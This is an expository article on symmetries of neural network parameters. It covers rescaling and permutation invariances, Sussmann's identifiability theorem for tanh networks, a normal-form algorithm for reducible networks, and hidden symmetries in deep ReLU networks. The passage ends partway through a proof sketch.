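# Symmetries of neural network parameters and the choice of a representative among equivalent weights

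## What does it mean for different weights to compute the same function?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, which are together called its parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function does something useful, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word. Two networks with the same layout and different parameters usually compute different functions. But in almost every architecture in use, one can change the parameters in certain ways, sometimes by a lot, and get exactly the same output on every possible input. Such a change is called a parameter symmetry. Symmetries make no difference to someone who only uses the network, but they matter to anyone who works with the weights themselves, for instance to compare two trained networks, average them, compress them or find out whether one is a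 copy of the other.

A very small network is enough to show the main ideas. It has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output:

f(x) = a · ReLU(w·x + b)

The neuron multiplies the input by an incoming weight w and adds a bias b. ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and the outgoing weight a scales the result. The three parameters form one point (w, b, a) in a three-dimensional space, just as a model with a billion parameters is one point in a billion-dimensional space.

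The realization map sends each point of this parameter space to the function that the network computes there. The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that the map sends to it. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, study what these fibres look like for ReLU networks. Training aims to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The loss depends on the parameters only through those outputs, so it is constant on each fibre.

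### One neuron worked through

Take the setting (3, −6, 2), so that f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 6). This function is zero up to x = 2 and then climbs with slope 6. A positive factor passes straight through ReLU, because ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z). The 3 can therefore move outside:

2·ReLU(3x − 6) = 2·3·ReLU(x − 2) = 6·ReLU(x − 2)

The right-hand side is the network with parameters (1, −2, 6). The setting (3s, −6s, 2/s) gives the same function for any positive number s, and these settings trace out a curve as s varies. As s grows, the incoming weight and the bias grow in magnitude without limit while the outgoing weight approaches zero. As s approaches zero, the reverse happens. The curve lies in the plane b = −2w, and a plot of a against w shows one branch of a hyperbola.

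Everywhere on the curve, the outgoing weight times the incoming weight is 6, and the outgoing weight times the bias is −12. These are the slope and intercept of the rising part of the function, 6x − 12. In this case the curve is also the entire fibre, because a one-neuron network that is zero to the left of 2 and has slope 6 after that must have a positive incoming weight w, a bias of −2w and an outgoing weight of 6/w.

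The identity is exact, and on a computer it holds up to rounding error. In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) trained a network with 20 hidden ReLU neurons and applied 200 random positive rescalings to it. The outputs changed by about 10⁻¹⁷ on average.

### Reordering, groups and orbits

With a second neuron the network becomes

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

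and there is a new way to change the parameters without changing the function: exchange the two neurons, each with its own incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The parameter point, however, jumps to a different place in what is now a six-dimensional space. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, about 10¹¹⁶⁶, and unless some of the neurons are identical each ordering is a separate point.

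Rescalings and reorderings both form groups. A set of reversible changes is a group if it includes the change that does nothing, the reverse of each of its changes, and the combined result of making any two of its changes in succession. For example, rescaling by 3 and then by 2 is the same as rescaling by 6, and rescaling by 1/6 undoes it. The orbit of a parameter setting is the set of all settings that the group's changes can reach from it. For the single neuron above, the orbit under rescaling is the curve.

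Two neurons have two independent scale factors, so their orbit is a surface, and swapping the neurons adds a second copy of that surface. Grigsby and colleagues work out such a case with the function |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its fibre consists of two separate pieces, one for each order of the neurons. Any continuous path from one piece to the other passes through weights that compute a different function.

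The quotient space treats each orbit as a single point. For one neuron with a positive outgoing weight a, this space has two dimensions, because there are three parameters and rescaling removes one degree of freedom. The products a·w and a·b serve as coordinates on it. If a can be negative, these products no longer identify the orbit. With positive a, the products 6 and −12 give the function 6·ReLU(x − 2), but the setting (w, b, a) = (−3, 6, −2) has the same products and computes −6·ReLU(2 − x). A full test of whether two settings share an orbit needs enough invariants to distinguish such cases. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives a set of orbit invariants that is necessary and sufficient for this.

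### The standard symmetries

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries of common network components, most of which come from one mechanism. Two adjacent layers compute W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, where g is an invertible matrix, leaves the result unchanged if σ(gz) = gσ(z) for every z, because g and g⁻¹ then cancel. Any biases in the first layer must also be multiplied by g. With no activation function, every invertible g works. With ReLU, g can scale each neuron by a positive factor, and with tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), g can change the signs of neurons. If σ acts on each neuron separately and in the same way, g can also reorder the neurons.

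With normalization and softmax, some changes to the weights leave the function the same without a compensating change in the next layer. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values to a standard spread over a batch of data, so multiplying those values by a positive factor beforehand has no effect (apart from a slight one due to the small constant that practical implementations add to avoid division by zero). Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same number to every score has no effect.

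| Component | Formula | What leaves the output unchanged | Size of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layers | W₂W₁x | g is any invertible matrix | h² dimensions |
| ReLU | W₂·ReLU(W₁x) | g rescales each neuron by a positive number | h dimensions |
| tanh | W₂·tanh(W₁x) | g flips the sign of any set of neurons | 2ʰ sign patterns |
| Any activation that all neurons share | W₂σ(W₁x) | g reorders the neurons | h! orderings |
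| Batch normalization | BN(Wx) | a positive factor on each row of W | one dimension per row |
| Softmax | softmax(Wx) | the same vector added to every row of W | one dimension per input |

A deep network has all the symmetries of its adjacent pairs of layers, so several rows of the table can apply to it at once. For example, a ReLU layer of 512 neurons has 512 continuous directions of rescaling as well as 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings of its neurons.

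### Symmetries of the function, of the loss and of the data

The symmetries described so far preserve the output on every input. This is the strictest notion of a parameter symmetry, and it is what the term means without a qualifier. Zhao and colleagues also describe looser notions.

A transformation can preserve the loss but change the function. Suppose a linear network computes Wx, and its loss depends only on inner products between the outputs for pairs of inputs, as in some methods that train without labels. Rotating all the outputs together changes them but preserves their inner products, so the loss stays the same.

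Other transformations preserve the outputs only on particular data. If the only training input for the one-neuron network is x = 4, then (3, −6, 2) and (3, 0, 1) are indistinguishable, since both give 12, but at x = 3 they give 6 and 9. An even weaker condition is only that an average over some distribution of inputs stay the same.

Weights can often be changed much more freely if the network's outputs must stay the same only on a fixed set of data. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit recipe for a batch of k inputs and a hidden layer with more than k neurons. If the activations of some k neurons on the batch form an invertible matrix, the weights of the remaining neurons can be changed freely. Solving a linear system then gives new outgoing weights for the k neurons that restore the original output on the batch.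 Earlier constructions handled only one input at a time. For a layer of 512 tanh neurons without biases, with ten inputs, one output and a batch of 100 examples, the recipe gives 4,532 independent directions of movement among 5,632 weights. The standard symmetries of the same layer, which preserve its output on all inputs, only reorder neurons and flip signs, so they allow no continuous movement. Two networks that agree on a test set may therefore not be related by any symmetry that preserves the function on all inputs.

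### Why an orbit can be smaller than a fibre

Every orbit of function-preserving changes lies inside a fibre, but the fibre can also contain points outside that orbit. The simplest case is a neuron that always outputs zero. Grigsby and colleagues consider ReLU(ax + b), which has two parameters, a and b. The settings (0, 0) and (0, −1) both give the zero function, but rescaling takes (0, −1) only to points (0, −s) with s positive, so it never reaches (0, 0).

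No continuous, reversible transformation of the parameter space that preserves every function can take (0, 0) to (0, −1). It would have to match the functions computed near one point with those computed near the other. But there are settings arbitrarily close to (0, 0), such as (0, 0.001), whose output is positive everywhere, while every setting close enough to (0, −1) gives zero on all inputs near x = 0.

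How much larger the fibre is than the orbit depends on the parameter setting. In another example from the same paper, a network has two hidden neurons, seven parameters and a final ReLU on its output. At some settings the fibre has two dimensions, which correspond to the two rescalings. At others it has five. At those settings, one neuron only ever pushes the output below zero, where the final ReLU cuts it off, so its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight can all vary without effect. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes the general pattern that when a function depends on only some of the parameters, the rest can move freely.

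*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls a setting of the weights identifiable if reordering neurons and positive rescaling connect it to every other setting that computes the same function. If some other transformation is needed, the paper calls it a hidden symmetry. For some architectures, including tanh networks under suitable conditions, researchers have settled whether the standard list of symmetries is complete, but the question remains open for most.

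### Picking a representative, and the comparison with physics

A canonical representative is the one member of an orbit or fibre that a stated rule selects, whichever member one starts from. For the neuron with products 6 and −12, the rule "make the outgoing weight 1" selects (6, −12, 1), and the rule "make the incoming weight equal to the outgoing one" selects roughly (2.45, −4.90, 2.45). Both rules fail for some other neurons. For example, no positive rescaling turns an outgoing weight of zero into 1. A network with several neurons also needs a rule for ordering them.

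Physicists call this procedure gauge fixing. For example, raising the voltage at every point of a circuit by one volt changes no current, so an engineer can define one wire to be at zero volts and measure from there. In electromagnetism and the theories modeled on it, the shift can vary across space and time. A gauge condition is an equation that picks out one description among all those that fit the same physical facts. Witten (2017) states in *Symmetry and Emergence* that gauge symmetries are redundancies in the mathematical description of a system, whereas global symmetries are properties of the system itself.

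In *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024) treat the network's function as the counterpart of a physical observable. They also note that rescaling is local, since each neuron has its own factor, much as a gauge transformation has its own value at each point of spacetime.

But the parallel is inexact in at least one way that matters in practice. The result of ordinary training depends on which representative it starts from, whereas a physical prediction does not depend on the gauge. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose the one-neuron network has input 4, target 10 and squared error as the loss. The settings (3, −6, 2) and (1, −2, 6) both output 12. After one step with a step size of 0.001, the first network outputs 11.59 and the second outputs 9.54,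 so they no longer compute the same function. Which of the equivalent settings training ends up in is a separate question.

Physicists who apply gauge vocabulary to neural networks acknowledge that it does not fit exactly. Terin adds a penalty to the loss that pulls each neuron towards equal incoming and outgoing norms, and notes that the strength of this penalty is not a gauge parameter in the physicist's sense, because changing it changes the training. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) explicitly does not claim gauge symmetry in the field-theoretic sense for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Another mismatch is that a gauge theory by definition groups together all descriptions of the same physical state, while the known symmetries of a ReLU network can leave weight settings that compute the same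 function on separate orbits.

Choosing a representative is only one way to deal with the redundancy. François and Ravera prefer to keep the symmetry and work with quantities that it cannot change, such as the product of two weight matrices in place of the matrices themselves. For the single neuron, this means using only 6, −12 and the sign of a. The sum of squared parameters does change, from 49 at (3, −6, 2) to 41 at (1, −2, 6). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that a quantity that changes in this way is a property of the representative and not of the learned function.

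We can also build the network without the symmetry. Suppose we freeze w₁ at 1 and w₂ at −1 in the two-neuron network and train only the other parameters. Rescaling a neuron would then change a frozen weight. So would swapping the two neurons, and no positive rescaling could undo that change, because multiplying −1 by a positive number never gives 1. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) tests such "asymmetric" networks and finds that the straight line between two separately trained ones passes through much better networks than the line between two ordinary ones. The trained asymmetric networks are often about as far apart in parameter space as ordinary ones, so the improvement does not come simply from their being closer together.

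## When can equivalent weights be reduced to one exact normal form?

A normal form is a canonical representative for a whole fibre. Two networks have the same normal form exactly when they compute the same function, so anyone who can compute the normal form can test two sets of weights for equivalence. To construct one, we need a complete list of the ways in which weights can differ without changing the function. Such a list exists for networks with a single hidden layer of tanh neurons:

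f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₕ·tanh(wₕx + bₕ)

Each of the h neurons has an incoming weight w, a bias b and an outgoing weight a, and the output has a bias d. The standard symmetries of this network are reordering the neurons and flipping the signs of all three of a neuron's parameters.

### Sussmann's theorem

Around 1990 the neural-network researcher Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether reordering and sign flips account for all equivalent weights. They do not if the network has redundant neurons. A tanh network is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

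| Condition | Why there is a redundant neuron | How to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A neuron has a = 0 | It contributes nothing | Delete it |
| A neuron has w = 0 | It contributes the constant a·tanh(b) | Add the constant to d |
| Two neurons have the same w and the same b | Their contributions are proportional | Merge them and add their outgoing weights |
| Two neurons have opposite w and opposite b | Their contributions are proportional, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | Merge them and subtract one outgoing weight from the other |

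In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that if none of these conditions holds, no network with fewer neurons computes the same function. He also proved that two irreducible networks of the same width compute the same function only if reordering and sign flips turn one into the other.

The parameters of an irreducible network are therefore identifiable. Each of the h neurons has two possible signs, and the neurons can be arranged in h! orders, so there are 2ʰ·h! equivalent settings, all different. This is 8 for two neurons, 48 for three and more than 10¹³²⁰ for 512. The theorem applies to almost all networks, in the sense that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are irreducible with probability one.

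Suppose that two irreducible networks compute the same function. Their difference is a sum of tanh terms and a constant that equals zero for every x. Sussmann showed that tanh terms and constants are linearly independent, provided that no term has w = 0 and no two have the same w and b up to a common sign. A sum of such terms is zero everywhere only if every coefficient is zero. The outgoing weights are not zero, so the terms must cancel in pairs. Each neuron in one network must then have a partner in the other with the same w, b and outgoing weight, up to a sign flip of all three.

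The independence is easiest to see if x can be complex. The function a·tanh(wx + b) then has poles, points where it becomes infinite. They lie on the vertical line with real part −b/w, spaced π/|w| apart, and the nearest ones are π/(2|w|) from the real axis. In an irreducible network, neurons with poles on the same line must have different values of |w|. The neuron on the line with the largest |w| has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of the others, so they cannot cancel it.

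That pole is enough to recover the neuron, except for the common sign of a, b and w. Its distance from the real axis gives |w|, its real part gives b/w, and its residue is a/w. We can then subtract this neuron from the function and repeat until no poles remain and only the constant d is left.

### Deeper networks and other activations

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) uses poles to prove a similar theorem for tanh networks of any depth. Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to the second layer becomes arbitrarily large, so a second-layer neuron has infinitely many poles clustered around the first-layer pole. Each further layer adds another level of clustering. This pattern determines the number of layers and the width of each, and its finer details determine the weights, up to reordering and sign flips. The full proof is in Fefferman's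 *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994).

Fefferman and Markel's conditions are stricter than irreducibility. All weights and biases must be nonzero, and the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value. If one neuron feeds two neurons of the next layer, the ratio of the two weights must not be a fraction whose denominator is at most 100 times the width of a layer. This last condition is there because separate sets of evenly spaced poles can merge into one, just as the odd and even integers together form the sequence of all integers. Random weights satisfy all these conditions with probability one. But Fefferman and Markel regarded the conditions as stronger than necessary and suggested looking for minimal ones.

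Other papers consider different activation functions. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved uniqueness for activations with σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0 and σ″(0) = 0, a class that includes tanh. *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks* (Kurková and Kainen, 1994) characterizes equivalent weights for one hidden layer with a quite general activation. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) addresses the question for S-shaped activations and also covers more complicated patterns of connections.

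All of these theorems exclude some exceptional weights, including the reducible ones. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) deals with reducible weights for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons.

### Keeping one copy of each network

Researchers tried to use the symmetries before anyone had worked out the reducible case. If every irreducible network has 2ʰ·h! copies, a search for good weights needs to cover only a region that contains one copy of each. In 1990, Hecht-Nielsen constructed a cone in parameter space that contains a reordered copy of every setting, and proved that a minimal search set exists, in which no two points are related by symmetry.

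*On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) showed that the symmetries form a product of Weyl groups, which are finite groups generated by reflections. With two neurons, the biases b₁ and b₂ are coordinates in a plane. Flipping the sign of a neuron reflects the plane in one of the axes, and swapping the neurons reflects it in the diagonal b₁ = b₂. The two axes and two diagonals divide the plane into eight 45-degree wedges. Unless its biases lie on one of these lines, an irreducible network has exactly one of its eight copies in each wedge, so the condition 0 < b₁ < b₂ keeps only one copy. For h neurons, the region 0 < b₁ < … < bₕ takes up a fraction 1/(2ʰ·h!) of the space.

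Chen et al. also found that the copies of an optimal setting all lie on one sphere, because reordering and sign flips never change the sum of the squared parameters.

In 1997 Stefan Rüger and Arnfried Ossen turned this into a procedure that flips every neuron whose bias is negative, then sorts the neurons of each layer by bias. Flipping a neuron whose bias is zero leaves the bias at zero, so for such a neuron we can instead require the incoming weight to be positive.

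This procedure works for irreducible networks, but it can fail for reducible ones. Consider

3·tanh(−2x + 1) + tanh(4x) + 2·tanh(2x − 1)

Writing each neuron as (w, b, a), the procedure turns this into (4, 0, 1), (−2, 1, 3), (−2, 1, −2). Changing the original outgoing weights from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1 leaves the function the same, but the procedure then gives (4, 0, 1), (−2, 1, 2), (−2, 1, −1). There are infinitely many such settings, because only the difference between the two original outgoing weights affects the function. Sorting and sign-fixing cannot reduce them to one form, since neither operation moves weight from one neuron to another.

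### An algorithm that also handles reducible networks

Farrugia-Roberts adds a step that removes redundant neurons before the signs and the order come into play. The algorithm has three stages:

1. **Remove redundant neurons.** As long as one of the four conditions in the table holds, apply the corresponding removal. Set all three numbers of the removed neuron to zero, so that the network keeps its width, and ignore that neuron from then on.
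2. **Make the signs standard.** Flip each remaining neuron that has a negative incoming weight.
3. **Sort.** Put the neurons in order of decreasing incoming weight, and break ties by decreasing bias.

In the example, the first and third neurons have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases, so they can merge:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (−2, 1, 3) | (4, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 2) |
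| After removal | (−2, 1, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After sign flips | (2, −1, −1) | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After sorting | (4, 0, 1) | (2, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The normal form is tanh(4x) − tanh(2x − 1), which has two active neurons instead of three. Merging the first neuron into the third instead would change the intermediate rows but not the last one.

The removal stage has to repeat its checks because one removal can make another possible. If the third neuron's outgoing weight were 3 instead of 2, the merged neuron's outgoing weight would be zero. The algorithm would then remove the merged neuron too, leaving only tanh(4x).

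Sussmann's theorem guarantees that the result is a normal form. No step changes the function, and the neurons left after the first stage form an irreducible network. If two networks compute the same function, their reduced networks therefore have the same number of neurons and differ only in order and signs. The last two stages standardize the order and signs.

With several inputs, each incoming weight is a vector. The algorithm makes the first nonzero entry of each vector positive and sorts the vectors in dictionary order. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) gives a version that deletes the redundant neurons, and its running time grows only as h·log h.

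Parts of the procedure also work for other architectures, since neurons with zero, constant or proportional contributions can occur in any layer of any network and can be removed in the same way. But larger architectures have other kinds of redundancy, for example from interactions between layers, so the procedure generally gives only a partial normal form.

### Fibres that join up

The fibre of an irreducible network is a set of isolated points. For tanh(4x) − tanh(2x − 1) in a network with two neurons there are eight of them. If the network has three neurons, the same function has infinitely many settings, because the spare neuron can be redundant in several ways:

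- It can duplicate one of the other neurons and share its outgoing weight, in any proportion. These settings form straight lines.
- It can have an outgoing weight of zero, in which case its incoming weight and bias are arbitrary. These settings form planes.
- It can have an incoming weight of zero and contribute a constant, which the output bias d cancels. These settings form curved surfaces.

Each piece has a copy for every order and choice of signs. The pieces extend to infinity, so the settings no longer lie on one sphere. The pieces also intersect. For example, the spare neuron (2, −1, 0) has an outgoing weight of zero and also duplicates the neuron (2, −1, −1), so it lies on both a plane and a line.

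By following these pieces, we can move a neuron into an empty place without ever changing the function. For example, if one neuron is (4, 0, 1) and another is (0, 0, 0), we first raise the empty neuron's incoming weight to 4, which has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero. Both neurons now compute tanh(4x), so we can gradually shift the outgoing weight from the old neuron to the new one. Finally, we lower the old neuron's incoming weight to zero. The move takes three straight segments in parameter space. We can swap two active neurons with three such moves, using an empty neuron as temporary storage. A variant of the move also reverses the neuron's signs.

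Farrugia-Roberts uses this construction to prove that the fibre of every reducible tanh network of this kind is connected. A path of straight segments joins any two points in the fibre, and the function stays the same along it. If the function needs at most half of the neurons, seven segments are always enough, because there is room to move all the active neurons at once. For tanh(4x) − tanh(2x − 1), this bound applies at widths of four or more.

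Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) reached a closely related result in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* by adding neurons to a minimal network. They assume that the smallest network that reaches zero loss has only one solution, up to reordering its neurons. If its hidden layer has r neurons, that solution has r! isolated copies. Adding one neuron joins all the copies into a single connected set, and in a deeper network adding one neuron per layer does the same. For r = 2, the set consists of 12 flat pieces. In six of them a neuron has zero outgoing weight, and in the other six two neurons have the same incoming weights. For r = 3, the set has 60 pieces.

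Şimşek and colleagues also prove that these pieces contain every solution, but only for certain smooth activations and a loss that covers all possible inputs. Tanh does not satisfy the conditions because sign flips produce further copies. The standard sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) does not satisfy them either, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

Reducible networks may matter in practice even though random weights are never reducible. In one of their small experiments, training led to reducible networks, at least to within numerical precision. The researchers generated data with a network of four hidden neurons and trained 50 networks with ten hidden neurons each to reproduce it, using an activation that does satisfy their conditions. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. The researchers could classify each of the 500 hidden neurons as either a copy of one of the original four or a member of a group whose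 outgoing weights cancel.

### Networks that are only nearly reducible

The normal-form algorithm depends on exact equality between numbers, which trained weights rarely satisfy. If we change the −2 in the running example to −2.001, the function changes by less than 0.002 at any input. But no two neurons match any more, so the network is irreducible and its normal form has three active neurons instead of two.

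Merging neurons whose weights are within a tolerance of each other does not always produce clear classes from which to choose representatives, because closeness, unlike equality, is not transitive. For example, suppose three neurons have the same bias and incoming weights of 2.00, 2.08 and 2.16. With a tolerance of 0.1, the middle neuron is close to both of the others, but they are not close to each other.

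Farrugia-Roberts's paper on nearly reducible networks defines the proximate rank as the fewest neurons a network can be made to need if each parameter may move by at most ε. A simple method gives an upper bound on this rank in worst-case time proportional to h². It drops neurons whose incoming weights are within ε of zero and fixes the signs of the rest. Each remaining neuron then joins an existing group if its incoming weight and bias are both within ε of those of the group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group. Finally, the method drops groups whose combined outgoing weight is close enough to zero.

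The bound can depend on the order of the neurons. In the example with three neurons, starting from 2.08 produces one group, while starting from 2.00 produces two. Sorting the neurons first would make the result consistent, but would give two groups where one is possible.

Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case would also give a fast method for a large class of difficult problems. The proof represents each neuron as a point in the plane whose coordinates are its incoming weight and bias. Merging neurons then amounts to covering the points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible, and a suitable arrangement of points can encode any formula of propositional logic.

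This result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses highly artificial arrangements. Clustering data points is also NP-complete in a common formulation, yet simple methods often do it well. A low upper bound on the proximate rank is useful even if it is not tight, because it proves that a smaller network computes nearly the same function. A high proximate rank does not rule out such a network, because networks with very different weights can also compute similar functions.

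How often trained networks are close to reducible ones is an open question. Farrugia-Roberts cites one piece of evidence, a 2021 study in which Casper and colleagues found many neurons with weak or strongly correlated outputs in trained networks. They could delete or merge these neurons, much as in Sussmann's four cases, without a large effect on performance.

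## What besides reordering and rescaling can leave a ReLU network's function unchanged?

If a tanh network has one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, reordering and sign flips account for all of its equivalent weight settings. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, reordering and positive rescaling do the same for almost all settings. Deeper ReLU networks can have further equivalent settings even if every neuron is necessary, and these hidden symmetries persist under small changes to the weights.

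### Creases in the function

Within a region of input space where no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network computes a single linear formula. A neuron switches where its weighted input plus bias is zero, and the formula usually changes there. With two inputs and one output, the graph of the function looks like a folded sheet of paper, with flat pieces that meet along creases.

The crease of a first-layer neuron is a straight line, or a hyperplane if there are more than two inputs. In deeper layers the creases have corners, and mathematicians call them bent hyperplanes. Take the second-layer neuron

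ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2)

The two first-layer neurons have their creases on the axes x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The second-layer neuron's crease follows the line x₂ = 2 from the left to the vertical axis, then the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 down to the point (1, 0), where it turns and continues straight down. It bends at the vertical axis because x₁ has no influence to the left of that axis, where the first neuron is off. The middle piece has slope −2, where 2 is the ratio of the second-layer neuron's two incoming weights.

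*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) uses this observation to recover a network's weights. Rolnick and Körding proved that, for all networks except a set of zero volume, a crease bends exactly where it crosses the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer. If one of two crossing creases bends, it belongs to the deeper layer, and if neither bends, both belong to the same layer. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons, because it depends on how much the later neuron's input changes when the earlier neuron switches off. The creases therefore determine the number of layers, their widths, and the weights and biases of the hidden layers, up to reordering and rescaling.

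The proof requires the creases of any two connected neurons to cross somewhere. It also requires the network's linear formula to change at every crease, so that all the creases are visible in the function.

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm only needs to query the network. It searches along random lines for points where the slope changes, and fits a hyperplane to the crease at each point. It then checks whether the crease still lies on that hyperplane far from that point. If so, the crease is straight and belongs to the first layer. The algorithm follows the other creases to the places where they bend. In experiments it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

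The position of a crease leaves open on which side the neuron is on. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing a neuron changes the output by a linear function, and several such changes can cancel:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Both sides have the same three creases, but rescaling cannot turn one into the other because it never reverses the sign of a neuron's input weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that this ambiguity can affect only the last hidden layer under Rolnick and Körding's conditions, and that it requires an exact cancellation between weights, which random weights almost never produce.

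### How a crease can disappear

Other hidden symmetries do not depend on any coincidence. The inputs to the second and later hidden layers are outputs of ReLU neurons, so they are never negative. This makes it easy for a neuron in these layers never to switch, or to be off wherever an earlier neuron switches. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* describes several mechanisms:

- **A neuron is always off.** This happens, for example, if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. All its weights can then vary, as long as it stays off.
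- **Two connected neurons are never on together.** The weight between them has no effect, because either the first neuron sends zero or the second one outputs zero regardless.
- **A later layer flattens what earlier layers built.** If the later neurons are off on both sides of an earlier crease, the crease leaves no trace in the function.
- **The outputs of a layer do not fill the space available to them.** If two neurons always have equal outputs, for instance, only the sum of their weights into each later neuron matters.

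A neuron that is always on also has no crease. If its inputs are never negative and its incoming weights and bias are all positive, ReLU passes its value through unchanged, so the neuron is linear. Changing the next layer's biases can then cancel a change in the neuron's own bias. For example, if h is never negative, 2·ReLU(h + 3) and 2·ReLU(h + 4) − 2 both equal 2h + 6.

The case of a masked crease is less obvious, and a network with two inputs, two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron is enough to show it:

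f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

The first neuron has its crease at x₁ = 0. But the output is zero unless x₁ is greater than 1, so the crease is invisible. Now add 2 to the bias of that neuron and subtract 2 from the bias of the second-layer neuron:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 2) − ReLU(x₂) − 3)

The crease has moved to x₁ = −2, and the function is the same:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Second-layer neuron before ReLU, original | Second-layer neuron before ReLU, shifted | Output of both |
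| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5 | 2.5 − 0 − 3 = −0.5 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

In the last row, the two networks differ internally, but the final ReLU removes the difference. Reordering and rescaling never move a crease, so this is a hidden symmetry. The symmetry holds for any shift t of at least −1, but with t = −1.5 the output at (0, 0) would be 0.5 instead of zero.

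Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved the general version. A second layer masks the crease of a first-layer neuron if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from that neuron, no positive weight from any other first-layer neuron, and no positive bias. The crease can then shift, within a limit, without changing the network's function if the second-layer biases are adjusted to compensate.

### Which architectures have identifiable settings?

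Hidden symmetries can arise in several ways, so it is not obvious that a deep architecture has any settings without them, called identifiable settings. Three results address this question, each for a wider range of architectures than the last.

Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert (2020) studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two neurons in the input and in each hidden layer. According to Grillo and Montúfar's summary of the result, these architectures have an open set of settings that are identifiable among generic settings. If a point is in an open set, all points close enough to it are too, so the set has positive volume. Generic settings, which make up almost all of the parameter space, avoid certain exact coincidences, such as three creases meeting at one point in the plane.

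In 2023 Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick studied networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Their paper, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, builds such a network layer by layer so that each new crease crosses all the creases of the previous layer, and then applies Rolnick and Körding's theorem. Neither result covers a network that first widens and then becomes narrower than its input, such as one with widths 3, 5, 2, 2 and 1.

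Grillo and Montúfar found two gaps in this argument. Rolnick and Körding's theorem compares only settings that satisfy its conditions, so it does not rule out another setting that violates them and computes the same function. The theorem also requires the crossings to be visible, and the 2023 construction does not appear to guarantee this. Grillo and Montúfar give an example with widths 2, 2, 2 and 2 in which two creases cross as intended, but the third layer is off around the crossing, so the crossing does not appear in the function.

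Their own theorem closes both gaps and covers far more architectures. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is an open set of settings that are identifiable among all settings, generic or not. The proof has three steps:

1. **Build one suitable network.** In each layer, the creases are nearly parallel and do not meet inside a chosen bounded region. Every crease of the next layer crosses all of them. At least one neuron per layer is on at each input in the region, so no later layer can erase an earlier crease there. Small changes to the weights preserve all this, which gives an open set.
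2. **Compare with other generic settings.** Two generic settings with the same function have the same visible creases, and the way these bend shows which crease comes from the earlier layer. The conditions for recovering the weights therefore carry over from one setting to the other.
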